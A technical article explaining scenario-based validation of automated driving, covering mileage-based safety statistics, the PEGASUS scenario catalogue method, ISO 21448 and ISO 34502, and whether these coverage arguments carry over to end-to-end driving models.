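# Scenario-based validation of automated driving, and whether its coverage arguments hold for end-to-end models

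## Why component tests and driven miles leave a gap

Scenario-based validation is a method for testing automated driving systems. Engineers build a catalogue of scenarios, which are structured descriptions of how a traffic situation unfolds over time, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. Each scenario describes the road, the conditions, the road users and what they do. Engineers then run the vehicle or its software through the scenarios in simulation, on a proving ground or on public roads. The method took shape in research projects of the late 2010s and sits between two older kinds of evidence, tests of single components and statistics from driven miles. Both are still in use, but neither is enough to show that a driverless car is acceptably safe, and the reasons explain much of how scenario testing works.

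### What is under test

No current automated driving system has to drive everywhere. Each has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers designed it to drive, such as motorways in dry weather below 60 km/h. The term is part of SAE J3016, an industry taxonomy that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to the roles of the human driver and the system (summarised in Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*). At Level 2 a human supervises all the time. From Level 3 the system drives within its ODD without constant supervision, though a Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over.

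The traditional automated driving system is a modular stack, which its developers split into separately specified parts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a typical one. It takes in camera, lidar, radar and map data, works out where the vehicle is, detects and classifies objects, predicts how they will move, generates candidate trajectories and turns the chosen one into steering and braking. A second channel can check these outputs and switch to a simple fallback, such as a safe stop. Each part passes the next an output with a known meaning, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds.

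An end-to-end model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Any internal stages are trained together to improve the final output, and no specification defines what the numbers passed between them mean. Tesla moved the city-street part of its Full Self-Driving software to a single end-to-end network with version 12, which reached customers in early 2024. The London company Wayve has worked on end-to-end driving since its founding in 2017.

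### What a component test shows

Testers evaluate a pedestrian detector, for example, by running it on images in which people have marked every pedestrian. They then compute its recall (the share of marked pedestrians it finds) and its precision (the share of its detections that are pedestrians). The test is inexpensive and repeatable, and a bad result shows which component needs work. ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics, requires evidence at this level. Salako and Muhammad note that it calls for safety requirements for software components, and for verification of single units and their integration.

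For many car parts, component tests are nearly sufficient. A laboratory can measure a curtain airbag's inflation time and fill capacity, and recreate the temperatures and impacts it will meet. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock contrast this example with automated driving, where nobody can specify the operating conditions of a street in the same way.

A detector's recall does not determine whether the car will crash. Suppose a detector has a recall of 99%, the camera delivers ten images a second, and a pedestrian stays in view for three seconds. If the misses are random and independent, the chance of missing this person in five given successive images is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, and the tracking software fills in occasional misses. But recall is also 99% if the detector finds 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every image and never finds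 the hundredth, perhaps because that person is carrying a large umbrella. The car then drives towards that pedestrian without detecting them. There may still be no crash, since the person may be standing on the far pavement. A detector that misses nobody can also cause a collision if it reports a pedestrian who isn't there on a motorway and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry.

Testing the component in the vehicle helps less than one might expect. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log for a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions within one narrow band of conditions, the monitor makes two needless interventions and misses two necessary ones. A log that recorded only the total of four errors would look the same if all four were missed interventions. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who use such coarse data cautiously can still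 be dangerously optimistic. Errors are also hard to identify. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

The obvious remedy is to forget the parts and watch the whole vehicle. Here the difficulty is one of numbers.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent of each other. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate lies below F, the tester needs a clean run so long that a vehicle with rate F would have managed it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C and solving for n gives

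n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F,

where the approximation holds because ln(1 − F) is very close to −F when F is small. At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, so the rule of thumb is three divided by the rate.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

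This is an optimistic lower bound. A vehicle exactly as safe as the average human driver would get through 275 million miles without a death only one time in twenty, and a vehicle ten times safer would still have at least one death over that distance about one time in four. After a single death, the distance needed for the same claim rises to roughly 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, rather than just bound it, Kalra and Paddock need about 96 deaths, so a safer vehicle takes longer to measure. At the human rate, 96 deaths means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

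Test driving can provide enough miles to support claims about less severe events. Police-reported injuries occurred at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would support the corresponding claim, and robotaxi operators have since published crash comparisons over much longer distances. But these comparisons need a human baseline. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that human crash rates vary widely with circumstances and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one. A fleet that drives only in easy conditions should be compared with people driving in similar conditions, not with an average that includes icy roads at night.

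### What a software update does to the miles

The derivation assumed one fixed probability F, and so a fixed vehicle in fixed surroundings, but developers change the software all the time. Koopman remarks that every update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. How much of that experience still counts depends on what the assessor can justify believing about the new version.

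Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how confidence gained before road testing changes the mileage required. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs that he or she can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic probability distribution that fits them. If the assessor has good grounds for 90% confidence, before any road testing, that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers, then 69 million miles without a death are enough to support the claim that required 275 million above. With only 10% prior confidence, 476 million miles are needed.

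When the developer releases a new version, the 69 million miles carry over in full only if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million further miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The old version's clean record cannot rule out that the old version was excellent and the update made it worse, so the evidence against that possibility has to come from miles driven with the new version.

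After a change, current practice often either reuses all the old evidence or discards it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). The paper gives an example of partial reuse, in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter driving can stand in for about 120 in summer. This is an easier case than a software change, because the vehicle stays the same and only the season changes. The paper leaves software changes for later work.

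The architecture matters in that harder case. An engineer who edits the planner of a modular stack can argue that the detector has not changed. Retraining an end-to-end model can shift every weight, so there may be no unchanged part. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further, judging that data from earlier versions of any machine-learned component will probably be of no use for a reliability claim, because nobody can explain what the component has learned. That seems too strong if the vehicle also has a simple, separately verified safety channel, which Zhao and colleagues expect to provide much of the prior confidence. Without such a channel, it is hard to see what would justify 99% confidence in a retrained network.

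The mileage formula is still useful. A commenter replying in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread concedes that its assumption of an unchanging vehicle is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a check on overclaiming. If a company's miles would not support its claim even under ideal assumptions, they do not support it under realistic ones.

### Scenarios as the middle level

Most miles are uneventful, and a tester learns little from them. Suppose a dangerously close cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles. A simulator or proving ground can stage a thousand of them, as many as a fleet would meet in 100 million miles of ordinary driving. When the next software version arrives, the tester can stage the same thousand again and compare the results case by case. Scenario testing therefore concentrates on situations that matter and is practical to repeat for each release. *Tree-Based Scenario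 Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) gives this repeatability as a reason for the field's turn to structured methods, since driving billions of miles is not feasible for every new vehicle or update.

Scenario-based validation also tests a larger unit than a component. In one situation that Schallau and colleagues describe, the subject vehicle (the vehicle under test) waits at a stop sign to turn left at a T-junction while an oncoming car approaches and a pedestrian crosses the road the vehicle will enter. To pass the test, the vehicle has to detect both, predict when they will clear its path, and wait. A detector that misses the pedestrian in two images does no harm if the vehicle still waits.

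Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, define scenario-based testing as deriving relevant test cases from a manageable set of scenario classes, where a test case is a scenario with pass and fail criteria. They conclude that distance-based testing becomes infeasible at Level 3. At that level the human driver is no longer a permanent backup, so the developer has to show that the system handles whatever the driver used to handle.

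A catalogue of "relevant" scenarios, kept to a "manageable" size, contains only what somebody put into it, so it can miss situations that no engineer thought of but that a vehicle can meet on a public road.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", is the standard that deals most directly with this problem. ISO (2022) published it as a companion to the older ISO 26262, which assumes that the intended function is safe and covers hazards caused by broken parts or software bugs. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous even though every part works as built. For example, the camera may work perfectly while the algorithm fails to recognise an overturned trailer. ISO gives examples of causes, including failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and singles out machine learning as an area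 where they are relevant. The standard excludes functions with well-trusted test methods, such as airbags.

In the standard's terms, a triggering condition in the scenario activates an insufficiency in an element, which then produces a poor output. That output, alone or combined with poor outputs from other elements, contributes to hazardous vehicle behaviour. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 motorway assistant in which one condition causes a sensing error and a wrong trajectory, and another keeps the driver-monitoring camera from noticing that the driver is inattentive. Harm follows only if both conditions occur in the same scenario while the driver is inattentive. Testing each component separately would not show how often that happens.

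ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive testing, says the aim is to prove that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. Developers work on the first part by testing known hazardous scenarios and changing the design, or by restricting the ODD. For the second, they have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which a draft of the standard labelled "Area 3", and turn them into known ones.

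Area 3 never empties, because traffic keeps changing. Neurohr and colleagues list new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, and human drivers who change their habits because automated cars are around them. A developer can only argue that the remaining scenarios are rare, and that argument again depends on the mileage formula. To claim with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets an unlisted hazardous scenario less than once in a million miles, the developer needs about three million miles without one, and a reliable way of noticing one if it occurs.

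### Whose categories

The standard's clause on known scenarios has separate headings for verifying sensing, the planning algorithm and actuation, followed by the integrated system. This order suits a modular stack, but an end-to-end model has no agreed boundary between sensing and planning at which to apply the first two checks, so its validation depends more on tests of the whole system.

Scenario tests treat the vehicle as a closed box, so a pass at a T-junction counts whatever is inside. It is harder to draw conclusions about the scenarios nobody ran, which are nearly all of them. A catalogue entry for a cut-in might list the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the duration of the lane change. People think about traffic in these quantities, and a modular planner receives much the same ones. Schallau and colleagues define their scenario classes over a map and a list of typed objects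 with positions and velocities, because that is what a vehicle's perception system usually produces. If a planner reads only such a list, a 12-metre gap at noon and one at dusk are the same case to it whenever the lists match. Perception still needs testing at dusk, but testers can do that separately.

An end-to-end model receives images and responds to whatever features predicted the right driving action in training. These may include the gap between vehicles, but also the glow of brake lights on a wet road, or a style of lane marking common in the city where most of the training data came from. The catalogue entry specifies neither of the last two. They are unmodelled variables, meaning anything in the system's input that the scenario's parameters leave open. Neurohr and colleagues warn that scenario testing often assumes that small changes in a scenario produce small changes in the result,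 and that learned perception can break this assumption after minor changes to its input. With an end-to-end model, the warning applies to the whole driving function. The network may respond very differently to two tests with similar parameters, so it is unclear how well a pass in one predicts a pass in the other.

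## How a scenario catalogue is built: the PEGASUS method

Much of the vocabulary and procedure of scenario testing comes from PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with a budget of about 34.5 million euros. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated a consortium of 17 partners, including five carmakers, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, and the testing company TÜV SÜD. Until then, manufacturers had used their own procedures. According to DLR's *PEGASUS* page, the project aimed to develop a generally accepted approach that would assess all vehicles by the same criteria.

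The PEGASUS partners worked on one example, a Level 3 "highway chauffeur" that follows traffic, changes lanes and makes emergency stops on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Its ODD excludes construction sites, motorway exits and extreme weather. The partners asked what level of performance people should expect of such a system, and how to verify that it achieves this level consistently.

### How safe is safe enough

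In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a talk for TÜV SÜD, Steininger (2019) explains why the project did not rely on mileage. Motorway traffic has one fatal accident about every 614 million kilometres. He estimates that an automated vehicle would need to drive 6.14 billion kilometres to show with 95% confidence that it halves this risk. The formula for a test with no fatal accidents gives about 3.7 billion kilometres for the same target. Over his longer distance, a car exactly twice as safe as human drivers would have five fatal accidents on average, so his figure allows for some.

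Steininger answers the question in his title with two criteria. The developer must follow ISO 26262 and the early version of ISO 21448, so that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The vehicle must also be expected to achieve a "positive balance of risk", meaning that it does less damage than human drivers do. The second criterion comes from a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 accepted that some technically unavoidable risk would remain.

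A balance of risk sounds like something one could calculate. Speh, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, the final report on Bosch's share of the project, explain why the partners could not reduce it to a single number. Nobody could guarantee that the catalogue was complete, and nobody could determine how often a given concrete scenario occurs. Without both, there is no way to convert test results into accidents per kilometre. Speh and colleagues split the accident probability into three factors, which in standard notation are

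P(accident) = P(potentially critical) × P(critical | potentially critical) × P(accident | critical).

Scenario tests mainly help estimate the last factor, since they start with the vehicle already in a dangerous situation. The other two depend on how the automated vehicle drives, so estimates based on recordings of human drivers can be misleading. For example, a highway chauffeur that keeps the legal following distance more strictly than people do will probably have more cars cutting in ahead of it. Human drivers also anticipate many situations and keep them from becoming dangerous, but no one knows how many.

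Bosch proposed judging instead whether the vehicle's behaviour had caused a critical situation or failed to reduce one, much as traffic law does. The partners decided they had too little time left to turn this idea into a metric. So the project still answered its first question with a comparison to human performance in selected scenarios, which is much weaker than a claim about accident rates.

### Requirements and recordings

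The method starts with a description of the system and its ODD, together with the relevant laws, standards and guidelines. From these, engineers derive what the vehicle has to do and the criteria for passing a test. Even this step depends on somebody thinking of the right case. In an early description, the highway chauffeur recognised a broken-down vehicle on the hard shoulder by its warning triangle. Bosch's engineers objected that the driver may not have put one out, or may have put it in the wrong place. They also pointed out that a car that doesn't measure the road's grip until it is in a bend detects too late that it is going too fast. In the revised description, the car gets information about the road's grip from roadside infrastructure before it reaches the bend.

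The second input is recorded data. *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues, describes how the project collected and processed it. Recordings came from test drives, studies of everyday driving, driving simulators and accident databases. The owner of each data set first converted it into a common format. Shared software then added quantities that nobody had measured directly, such as the time left before a collision, and calculated how likely each moment was to belong to a known scenario. The software used these likelihoods to cut relevant snippets out of long recordings and group them.

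Each snippet adds data to its group in the database, so a thousand recorded cut-ins, for instance, yield distributions of gaps and speeds. Pütz and colleagues also rate each scenario for exposure (how often it occurs), severity, and controllability by a human driver. A measuring car records other vehicles' positions relative to itself, so the recording is valid only for the way that car drove. To turn a snippet into a test, engineers have to convert these relative positions into absolute paths along the road, so that the subject vehicle can brake earlier or later than the original driver and change the outcome.

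### Three levels of description

The groups in the database are what PEGASUS calls logical scenarios. The term comes from Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, who noticed that the steps of ISO 26262 make contradictory demands on a scenario. Experts who discuss hazards at the start of a project need plain language. Engineers who write technical requirements need measurable quantities with ranges, and a simulator needs one exact value for everything. Menzel and colleagues therefore define three levels:

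- A functional scenario describes the road users and their relations in words, from a fixed vocabulary.
- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range. It can also include probability distributions, correlations between parameters, and conditions that link them.
- A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter.

Only concrete scenarios can run as test cases.

One example is the cut-in, in which another vehicle moves from a neighbouring lane into the subject vehicle's lane, so close ahead that the subject vehicle must change its planned motion to avoid a collision. The gap is the distance between the two vehicles' bumpers when the other vehicle crosses the lane marking. The ranges in the table are illustrative.

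| Level | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a straight, dry, three-lane motorway, a slower car moves from the right-hand lane into the middle lane, ahead of the subject vehicle. |
| Logical | Subject vehicle 20 to 36 m/s; other vehicle 15 to 36 m/s; gap 5 to 100 m. Condition: the other vehicle is slower than the subject vehicle. |
| Concrete | Subject vehicle 30 m/s; other vehicle 20 m/s; gap 30 m. |

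The word "slower" is now a numerical condition. Menzel and colleagues likewise express "a car follows a truck" by giving the truck the larger position value along the lane. A real test file would fix many more quantities, such as lane width and how long the lane change takes.

In the concrete case, the vehicles close at 10 m/s, so they collide after three seconds if nobody reacts. If the subject vehicle starts braking after one second, 20 metres are left, and it needs a steady deceleration of 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s² to match the other car's speed in time, which a vehicle in good order can easily achieve. At the lower end of the range, with a gap of 5 metres and the same speeds, they collide after half a second, before the brakes take effect. The same logical scenario therefore includes some cases that any system should manage and others that may be impossible for all of them.

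### Six layers

The three levels determine how precisely engineers describe a scenario. PEGASUS used a model with numbered layers to decide what the description should include. The model began with five layers, and researchers in the project added a sixth in 2018.

| Layer | Contents | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road geometry and topology, such as lanes, markings and curvature | Straight, three lanes |
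| 2 | Traffic infrastructure, such as barriers, signs and traffic lights | Crash barriers |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2, such as roadworks, cones and bollards | None |
| 4 | Movable objects and their relations, including all road users | The subject vehicle and the car that cuts in |
| 5 | Environmental conditions that affect other layers, such as rain that reduces grip | Dry |
| 6 | Digital information, such as detailed maps and messages between vehicles | Map available |

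The layers work mainly as a checklist, and they also keep weather and roadworks from becoming separate scenario types. A cut-in in the rain is still a cut-in, with different values in layer 5. The project's standard example, a subject vehicle approaching a traffic jam in a curve, has ten parameters at the logical level. Three describe the weather: temperature, rainfall in millimetres per hour, and droplet size in micrometres.

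A simulator can use those numbers to compute a radar's detection range. How a wet road looks to a camera is still not modelled. An engineer could add it to layer 1 or layer 5, but would first have to suspect that it matters.

### Why the list of motorway scenarios is finite

PEGASUS researchers derived their scenario categories from geometry. Earlier projects often listed scenarios from experience, and these lists could have overlapping entries, so that one situation fitted two of them. Another approach is to let an algorithm group recorded driving without predefined categories, but it can only find scenarios that appear in the recordings.

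The PEGASUS method starts with a subject vehicle driving straight ahead at constant speed and one other object, the challenger, that will collide with it unless the subject vehicle changes speed or direction. The challenger need not be at fault, and it need not be a vehicle. It could be a piece of lost cargo, for example. The collision can be at the subject vehicle's front, rear or side. The challenger starts in one of eight positions around the subject vehicle, such as directly ahead, or behind and to the left.

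Three impact areas and eight starting positions make at most 24 combinations, and many of these merge. For an impact at the front, only three starting situations need separate entries:

- The challenger is already ahead in the subject vehicle's path, like a slower car in the same lane.
- It is ahead but off to one side, and moves across. The cut-in in the table above belongs here.
- It is beside or behind the subject vehicle. It has to get past before it can end up in front, so every such path leads through the position alongside, and one entry is enough.

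Rear and side impacts reduce in a similar way. The list is finite because a crash between two road users always involves some part of the subject vehicle and some starting position. It also matches how accident researchers classify crashes, so their statistics can show how frequent and severe each category is.

The scenarios include other road users in simplified form. A car in the next lane that blocks an escape route is an "action constraint". It rules out one of the subject vehicle's possible responses but does not force the vehicle to act. A lorry that hides the challenger is a "dynamic occlusion". If the challenger swerved because of a third vehicle, the scenario includes that vehicle too, because an attentive system could have anticipated the swerve.

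The list leaves out crashes that involve only one vehicle, such as a skid off the road. It is also complete only in terms of where the vehicles are, not why a crash happens. Suppose an end-to-end model brakes hard on an empty motorway because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and the car behind runs into it. The list includes this crash as a rear impact by a challenger that started behind in the same lane. But the derivation assumes that the subject vehicle holds its speed, and the entry has no parameter for the shadow. Testers could run the scenario ten thousand times with different gaps and speeds and never provoke the failure. The researchers note that some entries are unlikely in normal traffic and become relevant once the subject vehicle brakes or changes lanes, but they left those driving states to later work.

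### From catalogue to safety statement

Once the logical scenarios and pass criteria are in place, testing begins in simulation. Software automatically varies the parameters of all logical scenarios and looks for collisions and other safety violations. Steininger adds that the simulation should find the borders of the regions in which violations occur. This stage tests the driving function, not yet the complete car.

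Testers then drive the complete vehicle through the critical cases on the proving ground. They add hand-picked scenarios, for example from the United Nations regulation on steering systems or from consumer safety ratings. Steininger shows a test on a three-lane track in which a soft, remotely guided dummy car cuts in from the right and two automated vehicles act as the surrounding traffic. Engineers replay the measurements from the track in the simulator to check that the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one.

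The last stage is driving on public roads. Testers can choose the route, the time of day and the weather, but they cannot arrange for another car to cut in at 30 metres. In the project's diagram, road tests have "no direct link" to the space of logical test cases. Testers use them to find surprises, which engineers add to the database. For an end-to-end model this may be the most informative stage, because real roads vary what the catalogue leaves out.

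Evaluators rate each test in four stages that differ in weight. In one of Steininger's examples, the vehicle fails the first two stages and still passes overall. The evaluators then combine the ratings into a risk assessment, which contributes to a final safety statement.

The PEGASUS safety argument gives reasons to believe that the method is suitable for producing evidence about motorway driving. The tested vehicle's safety has to be argued separately, although according to Speh and colleagues, some of the partners mistook the project's argument for one that the vehicle is safe. Steininger says that no valid statistical proof is possible before a system is on the market, so monitoring and improvement have to continue after launch.

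### What the catalogue takes for granted

During the project, Pütz and colleagues wrote that the release of automated vehicles strongly depends on verifying completeness, and that the database would need methods to show that it contains all relevant scenarios. By the end, Speh and colleagues considered completeness impossible to guarantee. They propose continued observation and an ontology, which is a formal model of the things found in traffic and how they relate. Software can recombine these elements into scenarios that nobody has recorded. This reduces the need for data, but experts still choose the elements, and an error in the model produces scenarios that cannot occur.

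The second assumption is that the vehicle handles all scenarios in a class in the same way. Testers rely on this when they divide scenarios into classes, run representatives of each, and apply the results to the untested cases. They then vary the tested scenarios slightly. Speh and colleagues argue that if the vehicle passes a scenario but fails a relevant variation of it, both the earlier pass and the division into classes are in doubt. To catch such errors, they suggest using the scenarios that the selection left out as the variations. This adds no extra work, since the method already includes robustness tests.

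The suggestion is sensible, but it works only for the parameters in the catalogue. If a vehicle brakes correctly for a silver car at 30 metres but too late for a car with a large photograph printed on its back, varying the gap and speed will not reveal the problem. An end-to-end model has no separate detector to examine for such errors, so evidence that two scenarios belong to the same class would have to come from the model's behaviour. PEGASUS includes no procedure for obtaining that evidence.

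Bosch's analysis comes closest to addressing this difficulty in its discussion of automation risks, which are situations that are dangerous only because a machine is driving. These scenarios look harmless at the start, so metrics that detect near-collisions in human driving will miss them. Scenario classes do not help much either, because no one knows in advance which function will fail. Speh and colleagues recommend searching for such risks systematically, then running each resulting scenario on a system known to have the weakness to see whether the test exposes it. This check should also work for an end-to-end model, for example one deliberately trained with a known flaw, but it does not help with flaws that nobody suspects.

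The third assumption is that the parameters are independent. Recordings yield a distribution for each parameter, but multiplying the probabilities of two values gives the probability of their combination only if this assumption holds. Suppose that one recorded cut-in in ten has a gap below 30 metres, and that in one in ten the other car is at least 10 m/s slower. If the two are independent, one cut-in in a hundred combines them. Otherwise, the share could be anywhere from zero to one in ten. It would be zero if drivers cut into small gaps only when travelling fast enough, and one in ten if every close cut-in came from a slow vehicle, such as a lorry pulling out to overtake. In the second case, multiplication underestimates the probability of the dangerous combination by a factor of ten.

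Menzel and colleagues' definition makes correlations between parameters optional. Measuring them takes far more data than measuring each parameter separately. With ten intervals for each of the three parameters, a joint distribution has 1,000 cells, and the cells that matter most for safety contain the fewest recordings. This is one practical reason to take Bosch's doubts about scenario probabilities seriously, even on a motorway.

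### Off the motorway

The number of combinations also grows quickly. If testers tried ten values for each of the ten parameters in the traffic-jam example, they would have ten billion concrete scenarios. A simulator that ran one per second would need more than 300 years. Every additional road user with three parameters multiplies the total by a thousand. In practice testers sample the space, but the same number of samples will be farther apart in a larger space.

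PEGASUS kept the numbers down by describing only the challenger in detail. When two cars leave a gap in the next lane, the size and position of the gap are enough, and the cars' speeds and paths aren't needed. This works on a motorway because most of the surrounding traffic moves in the same direction and matters chiefly as blocked space. At the T-junction from the previous section, the subject vehicle has to respond to both the oncoming car and the pedestrian, and the difficulty depends on the timing between them. The collision-point derivation did not cover scenarios with several challengers, which were left to further research. It also assumed that the subject vehicle drives straight ahead, whereas the vehicle at the T-junction is turning.

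Two German projects extended the work to city traffic. VVM, which ran from 2019 to 2023, used urban junctions as its example and aimed at Levels 4 and 5, where the system cannot count on a human to take over. Its researchers began to look beyond collision geometry for conditions that tend to accompany danger, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian, and tried to establish why these conditions raise the risk. They also put more effort into the structure of the safety argument. SET Level, which ran from 2019 to 2022, developed the matching simulation tools, with common interfaces that let companies combine their models of vehicles, sensors and road users.

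VVM's focus on causes is an improvement for end-to-end models, since we learn more about what can go wrong from a hidden pedestrian than from a point of impact. But VVM still covers only causes that people can name and that make driving hard for people or for familiar sensors, and a network may have difficulty for other reasons.

HEADSTART, a project funded by the European Union, set out to harmonise the national methods. *Common Methodology for Data-Driven Scenario-Based Safety Assurance in the HEADSTART Project* (Wagener, Weißensteiner et al., 2020) describes a process that keeps the PEGASUS layers and the database of logical scenarios. HEADSTART changed how developers use such a database but defined no new scenarios of its own. Developers query the database with the system's ODD, its manoeuvres and a list of events to which the system must respond. If the returned scenarios do not cover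 every event on the list, experts add the missing ones by hand. Experts can also add events too rare to appear in recordings, such as a pedestrian on a motorway. The process has extra provisions for communication, positioning and cyber-security, which matter more for connected vehicles.

HEADSTART also made the choice of test site more systematic. Engineers compare the sensors, surroundings and vehicle dynamics a scenario requires with what each site can provide, then assign the scenario to simulation, a proving ground or a mixture of real and simulated parts. The project made less progress on probabilities. Wagener and colleagues combine the distributions of the separate parameters into an overall probability for each scenario and exclude impossible combinations, such as a lead vehicle that starts behind its follower, but this does not correct the frequencies of the remaining combinations.

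### Shared formats

Companies that share a catalogue need a common format for its scenarios. ASAM OpenSCENARIO is a file format that describes what each road user does and what triggers each action. For example, a file can specify that a car starts its lane change when the vehicle behind is 30 metres away. A companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the road. PEGASUS and HEADSTART used OpenSCENARIO for their output. Many simulators can read these files directly, but a proving ground has to translate them into instructions for its robot vehicles. A newer version of the standard, from 2022, adds a language in which engineers can specify ranges of values, so it can also express logical scenarios.

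ISO 34504, published in 2024, sets out how to define scenario categories and how to tag scenarios with attributes such as the type of road, the weather or the manoeuvre of the other vehicle. With consistent tags, an authority can search two companies' catalogues for cut-ins in the rain and compare the results. Neither standard prescribes which scenarios a catalogue must contain or how many of them a vehicle has to pass.

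## How ISO 34502 derives scenarios and decides which crashes should be avoided

PEGASUS did not settle which scenarios every manufacturer should test or how well a system has to drive in them. ISO's *Road vehicles: Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), which engineers usually call ISO 34502, now addresses both questions, but only for limited-access highways. It sets out a process that runs from choosing scenarios to evaluating test results. Developers have to use it together with ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault.

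The standard grew out of work by the Japanese car industry. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association published the first version of its own framework in October 2020. Employees of Toyota, Honda and Nissan led the committee that produced *Ver 3.0* (2022), which added ordinary roads. The current edition, *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), also has scenarios for pedestrians and cyclists. ISO still lists the 2022 edition of its standard, so the international version still covers only motorways.

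### Three kinds of disturbance

ISO defines a risk factor as a condition in a scenario that makes harm more likely or more severe, and a critical scenario as one that includes at least one risk factor. A scenario can therefore be critical without coming close to a crash, such as a distant cut-in in heavy rain.

Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, describe the three categories of risk factor in the standard and match them to the stages of a modular stack:

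- Perception disturbances affect the sensors. Examples are light reflections and roadside objects. They correspond to the perception stage.
- Traffic disturbances come from the shape of the road or the behaviour of other road users, such as a dangerous cut-in. They correspond to planning.
- Vehicle-control disturbances make a manoeuvre harder to carry out. Examples are strong wind and the way the vehicle's weight is distributed. They correspond to control.

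A scenario can combine them, for instance when a car cuts in on a windy evening with the sun low ahead.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association bases its perception scenarios on the physics of each sensor. A radar signal can reach its target via the road surface and interfere with the direct signal. Raindrops reflect a lidar's light, and strong light saturates a camera image until details disappear.

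### The 24 traffic disturbances

For traffic disturbances between ordinary vehicles, ISO 34502 derives scenarios by combining the road sector, the subject vehicle's behaviour and the other vehicle's behaviour. A limited-access highway has no junctions or roundabouts, so three road sectors are enough: the main roadway, zones where another road merges, and zones where one branches off. The subject vehicle either keeps its lane or changes lanes. The other vehicle can cut in, cut out (leave the subject vehicle's lane), approach dangerously fast from behind (which the standard calls "acceleration"), or drive dangerously slowly ahead ("deceleration"). This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios.

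| Road sector | Subject vehicle | Cut-in | Cut-out | Acceleration | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main roadway | Keeps lane | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Main roadway | Changes lane | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Merge zone | Keeps lane | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Merge zone | Changes lane | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Departure zone | Keeps lane | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Departure zone | Changes lane | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

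Number 1 is the cut-in. Number 2 needs three vehicles, because a car leaving the lane endangers the subject vehicle only if it reveals a slower vehicle in front. The grid leaves out combinations that pose no threat to the subject vehicle, such as a car speeding up ahead of it.

Unlike the PEGASUS list, the ISO grid includes lane changes by the subject vehicle. It also has separate entries for the zones around slip roads, where drivers have to change lanes within a limited distance. The Japanese association compares its own traffic scenarios with accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan. This comparison is a good check on whether a grid includes the ways human drivers crash, but an end-to-end model may crash in other ways.

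### From words to formulas

Software cannot search recordings for "a dangerous cut-in" until somebody defines the phrase exactly. Reimann and colleagues translated the 24 descriptions into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". All 24 formulas follow one template:

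scenario = initially safe AND road sector AND disturbance

disturbance = initial condition AND subject vehicle's behaviour AND other vehicle's behaviour

In number 4, for example, the other car starts ahead of the subject vehicle, in the same lane or the next one. Until danger arises, both cars keep their lanes and the other car is slower. Number 12 is the same, but with a merge zone instead of the main roadway. "Danger" means that two cars are closer than the responsibility-sensitive safety distance, a calculated following distance that Reimann and colleagues set to about 50 metres at 100 km/h.

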